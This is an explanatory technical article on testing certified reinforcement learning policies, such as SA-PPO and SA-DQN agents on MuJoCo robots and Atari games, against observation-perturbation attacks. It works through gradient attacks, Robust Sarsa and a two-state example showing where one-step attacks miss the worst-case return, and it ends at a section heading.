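# Testing certified reinforcement learning policies against learned optimal adversaries

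## Perturbed observations, certificates and the worst-case return

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, to act by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation of its environment, picks an action and collects a numerical reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is its policy, today usually a neural network, and the total reward over an episode is its return. Attacks published from 2017 onwards showed that small changes to the observation, often too small for a person to notice, can sharply reduce the return of a policy that otherwise performs well. One family of defences, certified training, computes proven limits on how far the network's output can move when the observation changes slightly, and trains the network to keep those limits tight. Researchers assess the robustness of the resulting agents partly by proof and partly by testing. The hardest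 tests so far use a second agent, also trained by reinforcement learning, only to perturb the first agent's observations.

### The observation adversary

Walker2d, for example, is a two-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Its policy reads 17 numbers that describe the body's pose and motion, and outputs torques for the joints. An adversary between the sensors and the policy can shift each reading by at most 0.05 at every step. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) set this budget for Walker2d in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They applied it to normalised readings, so that the same limit works for angles and velocities. The adversary changes only the readings, so the policy computes torques for a slightly wrong pose, and those torques act on the real one.

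In symbols, the environment is in state $s$, the adversary replaces the observation by $\nu(s)$, and the policy $\pi$ draws its action from $\pi(a|\nu(s))$. The next state still follows from the true $s$ and the action. What limits the adversary is the perturbation set $B(s)$, which contains every observation it may substitute for $s$. In most of the experiments that matter here, $B(s)$ is a box:

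$$B(s)=\{\hat s : |\hat s_i - s_i|\le\epsilon \ \text{for every coordinate } i\}$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the budget. In Atari games, the observation is a screen image with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, and the usual budget is 1/255, or one brightness level per pixel.

Other work defines the perturbation set differently. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) gives each coordinate its own limit, because a robot's position and its joint torque have different measurement errors. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) limits the total Euclidean norm over the whole episode, which the adversary may use all at once or spread out. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and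 Xiang, 2026) also uses an episode-wide total. Over 1,000 steps, the Walker2d box allows perturbations with a combined Euclidean norm of up to $0.05\sqrt{17\times 1000}$, or about 6.5, so $\epsilon$ values for per-step and episode-wide limits are not directly comparable.

An observation adversary never alters the true state of the environment. This also distinguishes the setting from two others called "robust", in which the true state is altered. In one, the physics differs from training, for example because the robot is heavier or the floor more slippery. In the other, an opponent pushes the robot. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compares observation perturbations to noise in a car's GPS, which does not move the car.

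The tester freezes the policy network's weights during a test, and the adversary adapts to them. An adversary with white-box access can read the weights and compute gradients through the network, while one with black-box access can only run the policy and observe what happens. Most early attacks follow gradients and so need white-box access. The learned attack of 2021 needs only black-box access because it treats the policy as part of the environment.

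### The worst-case return

How badly can a fixed policy do within the budget? Write $\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)$ for the expected discounted return from state $s$ when adversary $\nu$ perturbs the observations of policy $\pi$. The worst-case return is the minimum over all admissible adversaries:

$$\tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s)=\min_{\nu:\ \nu(s)\in B(s)\ \text{for all } s}\ \tilde V_{\pi\circ\nu}(s)$$

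An adversary $\nu^*$ that attains this minimum is an optimal adversary. An attacker's access affects how easily they can find a damaging perturbation, but it doesn't affect this definition because the minimum covers all such perturbations, whether or not anyone finds them.

Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that the worst-case return satisfies a recursion of the familiar dynamic-programming kind:

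$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,[R(s,a,s')+\gamma \tilde V(s')]$$

Here $p$ gives the probabilities of the next state, $R$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards. The minimum in the recursion is over the adversary's choices at the present step, and the term $\gamma\tilde V(s')$ accounts for the damage the adversary can still do afterwards. An optimal adversary may therefore do less damage now to steer the agent to a state where it can do more later.

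The proof merges the fixed policy with the environment and treats the adversary as the agent. The adversary's actions are the observations in $B(s)$, and its reward is the negative of the victim's reward. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so a deterministic optimal adversary exists under the usual regularity conditions.

Zhang and colleagues (2020) give a toy example with three states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.99. Without an adversary, the best policy earns a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted return of 100. An adversary that can present any state as any other makes this policy choose wrongly every time, which reduces its return to 0. A policy that flips a coin in every state earns 50 with or without the adversary, because it ignores its observations. The example has no neural network whose errors the adversary could exploit, so the first policy is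 vulnerable because of how much it depends on knowing the true state.

A computer can solve the recursion exactly for three states by sweeping over them until the values converge, but with 17 continuous readings and a neural network, even the inner minimum is intractable. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* that finding the worst perturbations is NP-hard and that the number of trajectories to check grows exponentially with the length of the episode. So in practice people use attacks to bound the worst-case return from above and proofs to bound it from below.

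### What a certificate guarantees at one step

A proof has to cover every observation in $B(s)$ at once, and there are infinitely many. The cheapest method is interval bound propagation, which pushes the whole box through the network layer by layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule in terms of the box's centre $\mu$ and radius $r$. A linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ turns them into

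$$\mu' = W\mu + b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ has the absolute value of each weight. An increasing activation function simply maps the lower end of each interval to a new lower end and the upper end to a new upper end. The computation starts with radius $\epsilon$ around the observation and finishes with one interval per output. Every output that the adversary can cause lies inside these intervals.

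The converse fails, since the intervals usually contain values that no perturbation produces. Suppose two units copy the same reading and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but the rule gives an interval from $-2\epsilon$ to $2\epsilon$, because it treats the two units as if they could vary independently. Errors like this accumulate with depth.

Convex relaxation methods replace the network's nonlinear parts with simpler shapes that contain them, and the tighter versions keep some of the connections that the plain box loses. ReLU, a common activation, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. When the input's interval $[l,u]$ lies wholly on one side of zero, the unit is linear on that interval and needs no approximation. When the interval straddles zero, the method of Everett and colleagues encloses the unit between two parallel lines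 of slope $u/(u-l)$, one through the origin and the other through $(l,0)$. Because these bounds are linear, they can pass through later layers and keep their dependence on the original observation, which the plain box does not. Exact bounds would be tighter, but computing them is NP-complete.

The choice of bounding method depends largely on computation. Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimate that interval propagation takes about twice as much computation as running the network, and they chose a tighter hybrid that takes about three times as much. Tighter bounds are not always better for training. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports that the plain interval method is still the basis of most certified training, and that training itself tightens the intervals once the network is wide enough. An ordinary network tends to have bounds too loose to be useful, and certified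 training serves partly to find a network whose bounds are informative.

For an agent with a finite set of actions, the certificate either holds or fails at each step. Such agents often use a Q-network, which estimates the return that follows each action, and take the action $a^*$ with the highest estimate. If the proven upper bound on $Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)$ is at most zero for every other action $a$ and all $\hat s$ in $B(s)$, no adversary within the budget can change the agent's action. The action certification rate is the share of steps in an episode that pass this test.

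Continuous actions such as torques do not allow that. Any small change in the readings will move the torque a little, so the certificate is a distance, a number $U_s$ such that

$$\|\pi(\hat s)-\pi(s)\|\le U_s\quad\text{for all }\hat s\in B(s)$$

The certificate limits how far a perturbed observation can move the action, but it does not measure how much a torque error of that size harms a walking robot.

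### From single steps to the return

In the discrete case, certificates for individual steps also guarantee the return if they cover every action in an episode. The attacked agent then acts exactly as the unattacked one would from the same start, with the same random draws in the environment, and collects the same return. Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed this for their certified agent in the Atari game Pong, but only for the episodes they checked, since starting positions vary and nobody can enumerate them all. Oikarinen and colleagues decline to call such training a "certified defense" because it gives no certificate for unseen data.

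A certification rate just below 100% is much weaker than it sounds. At 98%, an episode of 1,000 steps has 20 at which the action might change. One change can send the agent into states that the clean episode never visited, and the certificates for the other 980 steps cover only the clean episode's states. Recovering a guarantee would require following every branch. With $m$ possible actions at each of $n$ uncertified steps, there are $m^n$ trajectories (the appendix of the 2020 paper prints this as $n^m$), or about 3.5 billion for 20 steps and three actions. Steps also differ in importance. As Kumar and colleagues point out, a Pong agent's move matters far more when the ball is about to reach the paddle than when it is flying away, but the certification rate weights both equally.

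With continuous actions, even a full set of certificates does not bound the return. Slightly wrong torques put the robot in a slightly wrong pose, which makes the next torques wrong too, and the robot may eventually fall. Ruling this out requires bounding the simulator's physics as well as the network, which is still hard in late 2026. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) certifies a network that stands in for a linearised version of the running robot Half-Cheetah together with its controller, and checks the network's relation to the real simulator only by experiment.

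A theorem does connect the two levels. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that the return lost to an optimal adversary, from any state, is at most

$$\alpha\,\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big),\qquad \alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\max|R|$$

where $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical action distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It explains why a policy that reacts little to perturbations is worth training for. As a guarantee it is nearly empty at common settings. With $\gamma=0.99$ the constant $\alpha$ is about 19,800 times the largest reward, while no two discounted returns can differ by more than 200 times that reward. The bound therefore has no content unless the distance stays below roughly 0.01 in every state. Methods that certify the return directly do exist, among them Kumar and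 colleagues' policy smoothing and the framework of Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, which treats the stability of single actions and a floor under the return as two separate things to prove.

### SA-PPO, SA-DQN and RADIAL

Three kinds of agent recur in the attack literature, and they build on two standard training algorithms. PPO adjusts a policy network directly and suits continuous control, while DQN trains a Q-network.

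SA-PPO (Zhang et al., 2020) adds a penalty to PPO's loss for the largest change in the mean action that any observation in $B(s)$ can cause. One version searches for this change with noisy gradient steps, and another uses convex relaxation to compute an upper bound on it, but only the upper bound yields certificates.

SA-DQN, from the same paper, penalises the Q-network if any observation in $B(s)$ gives another action a Q-value above the preferred action's or within a small margin of it. It also has a convex version and a version that uses search. The search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps on the observation and keeps the result within the budget.

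RADIAL, from Oikarinen and colleagues, combines the ordinary training loss with a second loss computed from interval bounds on the network's outputs. For a Q-network, this second loss penalises overlap between the interval of the action taken and the intervals of worse actions, in proportion to how much worse those actions are. For PPO, it is an upper bound on the ordinary loss under perturbation.

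### Reading an attack result

For a fixed policy and a fixed budget, everything known about the worst-case return fits into one line:

$$\text{proven lower bound}\ \le\ \text{worst-case return}\ \le\ \text{return under any attack found so far}$$

The right-hand side follows from the definition, since a minimum over all adversaries cannot exceed the result of any one of them. Testers measure an average over a few dozen episodes, so the inequality holds up to sampling error. Each stronger attack lowers the upper bound, but an attack that doesn't lower it is no evidence that the next one will fail.

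The upper bound from one attack can fall sharply under a stronger attack, as one SA-PPO agent shows. The convex version trained on Hopper, a one-legged robot, earned 3,704 without an attack and 3,698 under the weakest of the gradient attacks in the 2020 paper. Another attack in the same paper, with the same budget of 0.075, reduced its return to 1,224. The 3,698 was a correct measurement, but treating it as the agent's robustness would have been wrong by a factor of three. The learned adversaries of 2021 reduced the return of SA-PPO agents further.

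Such a collapse refutes the claim that the agent is robust in practice, but it does not necessarily contradict the certificate. The torques may have stayed within $U_s$ at every step while the robot fell. To contradict the certificate, an attack within the certified budget would have to change a certified action or push the expected return below a proven lower bound. The likely explanation would then be a mistake in the code or in the proof.

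Neither a failed proof nor a failed attack settles whether an agent is robust. On Pong, the SA-DQN agent trained by search had an action certification rate of 0, but it still scored the full 21 when Zhang and colleagues attacked it with PGD. Its bounds were too loose to prove anything, and the PGD test could not show that it was safe. The convex version had the same score under the same attack and a certification rate of 1. For that agent, on the episodes tested, the certified lower bound and the score under attack are both 21, so no adversary with the same budget can lower the score.

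## Gradient attacks and why they miss the worst case

The PGD test that the Pong agents passed belongs to a family of attacks that work one step at a time. At each step, the attacker runs a new search of the box $B(s)$ around the current observation for the perturbed observation $\hat s$ that does best on some immediate objective, such as making the agent's preferred action unlikely. The attacks differ mainly in the objective, and nearly all of them search by following its gradient with respect to the observation.

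### Making the preferred action less likely

The simplest of these attacks came from image classification. Take a linear function $g(x)=w\cdot x$ and let every coordinate of $x$ move by at most $\epsilon$. The output rises most when each coordinate moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the total rise is $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. Atari agents commonly read four stacked images of 84 by 84 pixels, which makes 28,224 numbers, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) treats the network as linear around the current observation and takes one such step:

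$$\hat s = s+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(s)\big)$$

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied FGSM to agents on four Atari games. Their $J$ is the cross-entropy between the agent's action probabilities and a distribution with all its weight on the preferred action $a^*$, which equals $-\log\pi(a^*|s)$. Raising $J$ lowers the probability of $a^*$, which is the MinBest objective. This objective is based on the assumption that the preferred action is good, which is reasonable for a well-trained agent.

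A DQN agent takes the action with the highest Q-value. A tiny change in the observation almost never changes which action that is, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore computed the attack by passing the Q-values through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities. The agent still took the action with the highest Q-value during play.

With $\epsilon=0.001$, the attack often cut the return by half or more for agents trained with any of three algorithms. This $\epsilon$ is about a quarter of one brightness level in an image with the usual 8 bits per pixel. Storing the image in that format would erase the perturbation, so the attacker has to write directly to the network's floating-point input. Perturbations computed on one policy also lowered the return of other policies trained for the same game, though by less. An attacker without access to a policy's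 weights can therefore train a substitute policy and compute the perturbations on that.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with $K$ smaller ones and recomputes the gradient after each. The version that Zhang and colleagues ran on their DQN agents in 2020 is

$$s^{k+1}=s^k+\frac{\epsilon}{K}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{s^k}J(s^k)\big),\qquad s^0=s,$$

with $a^*$ fixed at the action preferred in $s$. Since $K$ steps of size $\epsilon/K$ cover at most $\epsilon$ in any coordinate, the result never leaves the box. It also means that a 50-step attack reaches no further than a 10-step attack and only follows the bends of the network more closely.

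A gradient attack can be enough against an undefended agent. Ten steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255 took an ordinary DQN agent on Pong from 21 points to −21. That is the lowest possible score, so even an adversary that planned ahead could not have done more.

### Lowering the value of the action

MinBest lowers the probability of the agent's best action, regardless of which actions become more likely instead. Suppose an agent has three actions worth 10, 9 and −50, which it takes with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Moving 0.4 of probability from the best action to the one worth 9 lowers the average value by 0.4, while moving 0.1 to the one worth −50 lowers it by 6. The first shift does much less harm, but it ranks higher under MinBest because it takes more probability from the best action.

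Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) made this objection in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* and proposed raising the probability of the worst action instead. The worst action, $a_w$, is the one with the lowest $Q(s,a)$, the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. Along with the policy, many training algorithms learn an estimate of such values in a separate network called the critic, which the attacker can reuse. The crudest version of the attack draws random noise several times at each step and keeps the draw whose action has the lowest value. A gradient version minimises $-\log\pi(a_w|\hat s)$.

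When actions are continuous there is no list to pick the worst one from, so the attacker follows the gradient of $Q$ towards actions of lower value. It is easy to get this slightly wrong. The policy receives the perturbed observation $\hat s$, but its action takes effect in the true state $s$, so the quantity to minimise is $Q(s,\pi(\hat s))$. The 2017 algorithm followed the gradient of $Q(\hat s,\pi(\hat s))$, which has two parts:

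$$\nabla_{\hat s}\,Q(\hat s,\pi(\hat s))=\frac{\partial Q}{\partial s}+\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial s}$$

The part $\partial Q/\partial s$ measures how much worse off the agent would be if it really were in $\hat s$. It never is, so this part pulls the search towards observations of bad situations, whether or not they provoke bad actions. Zhang and colleagues corrected the attack by holding the first argument at the true state $s^0$:

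$$s^{k+1}=s^k-\eta\,\mathrm{proj}\big[\nabla_{s^k}Q(s^0,\pi(s^k))\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\mathrm{proj}$ keeps the result in $B(s)$. They found the corrected attack more successful. The original attack's gradient gave a poor direction, but the attack could still work because it used the right criterion to choose among points along that direction. It sampled several and kept the one with the lowest $Q(s^0,\pi(\hat s))$.

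However, if the critic has learned the values badly or its gradients are uninformative, the search goes the wrong way and the agent may look robust as a result. PPO has a further problem because its critic estimates only $V(s)$, the value of a state, and not the value of individual actions. For PPO agents, the 2020 paper therefore used a substitute attack that searches the box for the observation with the lowest $V(\hat s)$. This brings back the fault that the correction had removed. An agent that sees a dangerous situation tends to act cautiously, and caution may do it no harm. On Humanoid, a simulated human body with 376 readings, an ordinary PPO agent earned 5,271 without an attack and 5,495 under this one. The difference could be noise, but the attack did no damage. According to the reply to the paper's reviewers, the cautious action sometimes keeps the agent from failing. Low damage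 from the critic attack is therefore weak evidence that a PPO agent is robust.

### Moving the action as far as possible

Zhang and colleagues proposed two attacks that do without the agent's own critic. Maximal action difference (MAD) does without values altogether and looks for the observation that moves the agent's action distribution furthest from its normal one:

$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\big)$$

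The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ is a measure of how much two distributions differ, and is 0 when they are the same. In continuous control, a PPO agent usually draws its action from a Gaussian distribution whose mean $\mu(s)$ comes from the network and whose covariance $\Sigma$ is the same in all states. The objective then reduces, up to a constant factor, to a weighted squared distance between two means:

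$$\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

Ordinary gradient ascent on this expression makes no progress if it starts from the true observation, where the expression is at its minimum. By the chain rule, its gradient is $2\,G^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s))$, where $G$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\mu$ at $\hat s$. At $\hat s=s$ the difference of the means is zero, so the gradient is zero too. MinBest avoids this problem because the probability of the preferred action generally has a nonzero gradient there.

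The 2020 paper's remedy is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds Gaussian noise to the gradient at every step. The gradient is zero at the first step, so the noise alone determines where the observation moves. From the second step on, the means differ and the gradient pushes the observation further out. If each coordinate has a limit, the attacker moves every coordinate by a fixed amount in the direction of the noisy gradient's sign, then clips the result to the allowed range. The noise moves the search off the starting point but does not guarantee that it ends at the best observation in the box.

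Even a perfect search could miss the most harmful perturbation, because MAD scores perturbations only by how far they move the mean action. Within a small box the network is nearly linear, so a perturbation $\delta$ and its opposite $-\delta$ move the mean action about the same distance in opposite directions. One may tip the robot over while the other steadies it, but MAD scores them about equally, and which one the search finds depends on the noise at the first step.

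The case for MAD rests on the 2020 theorem that bounds the lost return by a constant times a total variation distance. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) corrects the constant to $2\max|R|/(1-\gamma)^2$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this is 20,000 times the largest reward instead of about 19,800, which makes little practical difference. The theorem guarantees only that the return cannot fall much if the action distribution hardly changes. A large change may lower the return, leave it unaffected or even raise it.

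MAD is also a less informative test for SA-PPO agents in particular, because they have already been trained against it. The penalty in SA-PPO training is the quantity that MAD maximises, maximised over the same box.

### Robust Sarsa

Robust Sarsa (RS), the other attack from the 2020 paper, goes back to action values but learns them anew for the policy under test. The tester runs the frozen policy, records transitions $(s_i,a_i,r_i,s_i',a_i')$ (state, action, reward, next state, next action, hence "Sarsa") and trains a network $Q$ to minimise

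$$\sum_i\big[r_i+\gamma Q(s_i',a_i')-Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2+\lambda\sum_i\max_{\hat a\in B(a_i)}\big(Q(s_i,\hat a)-Q(s_i,a_i)\big)^2$$

The sum on the left is the usual temporal-difference loss. It measures how far the value of an action is from the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the agent's next action. Because the policy no longer changes, this learning problem is easier than learning a critic while the policy is being trained.

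The sum on the right is the robustness term, weighted by $\lambda$. The recorded actions all lie close to what the policy normally does. Away from them the network has to extrapolate, and its value estimate may drop sharply after a tiny change in torque, even though the simulator shows no such drop. An attack that follows gradients would move towards that false drop. The robustness term penalises the largest change in $Q$ within a small box around each recorded action, for example one extending 0.05 in every direction when actions range from 0 to 1. The box starts at size zero and grows during training. Zhang and colleagues bounded this largest change with convex relaxation, the technique behind the certified versions of SA-PPO, but used it here to build an attack.

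After learning $Q$, the attacker uses it to run the corrected critic attack. This second stage needs gradients through the policy, so RS is a white-box attack, although learning $Q$ requires no access to the policy's weights.

The robustness term usually strengthens the attack, sometimes greatly. On Hopper, the same attack on an ordinary PPO agent left a return of 2,757 without the term and 779 with it. On Walker2d, the returns were 2,225 and 914. On Humanoid, the term weakened the attack, leaving a return of 1,036 instead of 716. The best $\lambda$ differs between agents, so the reported result is the lowest return from attacks using several trained versions of $Q$. Similarly, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) found that settings that make a learned attack strong against one agent are often ineffective against another.

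### What the attacks did to ordinary PPO agents

Zhang and colleagues ran all these attacks on PPO agents trained without any defence. The table gives the average return over 50 episodes. The budget was 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.075 for the other two robots.

| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 | 4,620 | 5,271 |
| Random noise | 2,915 | 4,480 | 5,648 |
| Critic | 1,799 | 4,589 | 5,495 |
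| MAD | 1,505 | 4,469 | 1,140 |
| Robust Sarsa | 779 | 914 | 1,036 |
| RS and MAD combined | 734 | 927 | 884 |

On Hopper, each more elaborate attack reduced the return more, and RS removed three quarters of it. On Walker2d, random noise, the critic attack and MAD each removed at most about 3% of the return, while RS removed 80%. A tester using only the first three attacks would have concluded that the agent was robust, even though it had not been trained for robustness. The combined attack, which minimises a weighted sum of the RS and MAD objectives, was stronger than RS on two of the three robots.

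One reviewer of the paper objected that the adversaries were weak. The authors replied that RS and MAD "are not weak", since both did considerably more damage than the commonly used critic attack. The table supports that comparison for Hopper and Humanoid, and for RS on Walker2d. But doing more damage than a weaker attack does not show how close either one comes to the worst case. In the same reply, the authors called MAD myopic because it maximises a difference at one step without aiming at the total reward, and gave this as the reason RS does better.

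More recent measurements agree with most of this. In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), Li, Lv and colleagues ran the attacks on newly trained, undefended agents. Their Hopper agent earned a reward of 3,081 without an attack, 2,035 under the critic attack, 1,763 under MAD and 756 under RS. On Walker2d, the critic attack and MAD again had almost no effect, lowering the reward from 4,662 to 4,584 and 4,507, while RS lowered it to 1,062. On HalfCheetah, MAD was slightly more damaging than RS, with rewards of 918 and 1,049 respectively.

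### A case where planning matters

None of these attacks accounts for what the adversary will do at later steps. MinBest and MAD ignore the future entirely. The critic attack and RS use $Q(s,a)$, which includes all later rewards but is estimated for a policy that acts on true observations. They therefore pick the perturbation that would do the most damage if the attack stopped after the current step, even though it continues.

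A two-state example shows how far a gradient attack can fall short of the worst case. It is an instance of a construction in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021). The agent starts in $s_1$, where action $a_1$ leads to $s_2$ with no reward and $a_2$ ends the episode with a reward of 2. In $s_2$, both actions end the episode, $a_1$ with a reward of 10 and $a_2$ with a reward of −10. Rewards are not discounted. The agent picks $a_1$ with probability 0.8 in $s_1$ and 0.9 in $s_2$. By perturbing the observation, the adversary can shift each of these probabilities by up to 0.5, within the limits of 0 and 1.

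Without an attack, reaching $s_2$ is worth $0.9\times10-0.1\times10=8$. The return from the start is therefore $0.8\times8+0.2\times2=6.8$.

The one-step attacks all agree on what to do here. The preferred action is $a_1$ in both states, so MinBest lowers its probability to 0.3 in $s_1$ and to 0.4 in $s_2$. The critic attack compares 8 with 2 in $s_1$ and 10 with −10 in $s_2$, and makes the same two shifts. MAD, with distance measured by total variation as in the theorem, also makes them, because a probability of 0.8 or 0.9 has much more room to fall than to rise. Under all three, $s_2$ is now worth $0.4\times10-0.6\times10=-2$, and the return is

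$$0.3\times(-2)+0.7\times2=0.8$$

That looks like a thorough attack, since it removes 88% of the return. The Bellman recursion for the optimal adversary gives the true worst case. For an episode this short, the calculation can start from the end. Write $q$ for the perturbed probability of $a_1$ in $s_2$ and $p$ for the one in $s_1$:

$$\tilde V(s_2)=\min_{0.4\le q\le 1}\big[10q-10(1-q)\big]=-2\quad\text{at } q=0.4$$

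$$\tilde V(s_1)=\min_{0.3\le p\le 1}\big[p\,\tilde V(s_2)+2(1-p)\big]=\min_{0.3\le p\le 1}\big[2-4p\big]=-2\quad\text{at } p=1$$

The optimal adversary treats $s_2$ just as the one-step attacks do, but in $s_1$ it does the opposite and makes the agent certain to take $a_1$, the action the agent already prefers. Without an attack in $s_2$, this would raise the return by 1.2, from 6.8 to 8. The attack in $s_2$ then lowers it by 10, to −2. The one-step attacks lower the return by 3 in $s_1$. They also lower it by 10 whenever the agent reaches $s_2$, but their attack in $s_1$ leaves only a 30% chance of that, so the average loss in $s_2$ is also 3.

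The calculation needs a list of the states and the transition probabilities, and a tester of a walking robot has neither.

The adversary's best choice in this example also depends on its budget $\delta$, the amount by which it can shift each probability. Under attack, $s_2$ is worth $8-20\delta$. The adversary gains by sending the agent there when this value is below 2, the reward for leaving early, which requires $\delta>0.3$.

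| Allowed shift | Return under the one-step attacks | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | −6.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | −8.0 |

The one-step attacks are optimal up to a shift of 0.3. Beyond that they do less damage than the optimal attack, and from about 0.55 their damage shrinks as the budget grows, because they more reliably keep the agent out of the state where they could hurt it. The worst-case return can never rise with the budget, since a larger box of allowed shifts contains the smaller one. If the return under an attack rises with $\epsilon$ by more than sampling noise, the attack falls short of the worst case at the larger $\epsilon$.

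MAD's effect here depends on the choice of distance. With the KL divergence in the order given earlier, the distance from any probability below 1 to probability 1 is infinite. MAD would then push both probabilities up to 1, and the agent would collect 10, more than it does without an attack. Gaussian policies with a fixed covariance do not have this problem. Still, the example shows that the size of a change in action can be a poor measure of how much reward the agent loses.

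A gradient can account for later attacks if it uses the right values. Li and colleagues derived the gradient of the attacked return with respect to the perturbation $\vartheta_s$ that the adversary adds in state $s$. Up to a positive factor for how often the attacked agent visits $s$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|s+\vartheta_s)}\big[\,Q^{\pi\circ\nu}(s,a)\,\nabla_{\vartheta_s}\log\pi(a|s+\vartheta_s)\,\big]$$

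where $Q^{\pi\circ\nu}$ is the action value when the attack $\nu$ continues at all later steps. The critic attack has the clean $Q^\pi$ in that place. In $s_1$ the clean value of $a_1$ is 8, so the critic attack pushes the agent away from it. Under attack the value is −2, lower than the 2 for leaving, and the gradient changes sign. The difficulty is that $Q^{\pi\circ\nu}$ depends on the adversary's own behaviour, so the attacker has to re-estimate it whenever the adversary changes. Robust Sarsa can learn its values once because the policy is fixed and nobody disturbs it while it is being watched.

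### What the lemmas on one-step attacks prove

Sun and colleagues generalized examples like this. They say that an attack has an optimal formulation if every solution of its objective is an optimal adversary, for every environment, policy and budget. A single counterexample shows that a formulation is not optimal, and they give one for each of four objectives. They prove a stronger result about MinBest than about the other three.

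For MinBest, there is an environment and a policy for which no solution of the objective is an optimal adversary. An attacker with unlimited computing power who minimised the probability of the best action exactly, at every step, would still miss the worst case there. The proof uses the two-state construction. It works whenever the reward for leaving early lies between the value of $s_2$ under attack and its clean value, as 2 lies between −2 and 8. (The printed condition has $r_2$ in one place where the argument needs $r_1$.)

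The other three objectives are raising the probability of the worst action, lowering the expected $Q$-value (which covers both the critic attack and RS), and MAD. For these, the lemmas state only that in some environment at least one solution is not optimal. Another solution of the same objective may be optimal, but an attacker who has only the objective cannot tell the two apart. The simplest case is a tie. Suppose three actions have rewards of 10, 5 and 0, and the attacker can add 0.2 to the probability of the worst action. Taking the 0.2 from the best action lowers the expected reward by 2, while taking it from the middle action lowers it by only 1. Both solve the first objective because they raise the worst action's probability by the same amount.

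The two-state example shows more than these weaker lemmas state. With a shift of 0.5, the critic attack and MAD under total variation each have exactly one solution. In both cases, that solution leaves 0.8 where −2 was possible, so neither objective yields an optimal adversary in this environment.

The lemmas do not imply that one-step attacks miss the worst case in every environment. These attacks find it in this environment when the shift is 0.2, and PGD found it on Pong. The lemmas also concern exact solutions, whereas a real attack takes perhaps ten gradient steps through a nonlinear network and may not reach the best value of its objective. If the return stays high under an attack, the agent may be robust, the search may have failed, or the objective may have been wrong, and the return alone is not enough to determine which.

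### How much the short horizon costs in practice

The one-step objective that does the most damage varies from agent to agent, so a tester who picks one in advance may well pick the weakest. Sun and colleagues compared several on undefended Atari agents, with budgets well below the usual 1/255 for most games. A DQN agent on RoadRunner scored 46,278 normally, 36,074 under MAD, 17,012 under MinBest and 5,765 under an attack on its Q-values. On Boxing, the DQN agent's score fell from 96 to 53 under MinBest, but only to 88 under the attack on Q-values and 95 under MAD. On Seaquest, an agent trained with the algorithm A2C fell from 1,752 to 356 under MinBest and to 46 under MAD.

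Such attacks may be even less effective against agents with memory. World-model agents, which learn to predict their environment, summarize past observations in an internal state that they carry from step to step. According to *CIVA* (2026), this state smooths out isolated pixel noise, so the effects of greedy single-frame attacks do not easily accumulate over a long episode.

Adversaries that learn to plan provide the best direct evidence that even RS does not find the worst case. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the Hopper agent that scored 756 under RS scored only 79 against an adversary trained by reinforcement learning within the same budget.

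RS is still worth using, though. Andam and colleagues tested 24 agents, from eight training methods on three robots, against RS and two kinds of adversary trained by reinforcement learning. They tried hundreds of settings for each attack. RS lowered the agent's return the most in 13 of the 24 cases, often by a small margin. That is more cases than one might expect, because they had already discarded agents that did badly against a smaller set of RS attacks, and this selection favours agents that resist RS. An optimal adversary does at least as much damage as any RS attack, so in those 13 cases neither trained adversary had reached the optimum.

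## Training an adversary by reinforcement learning (SA-RL)

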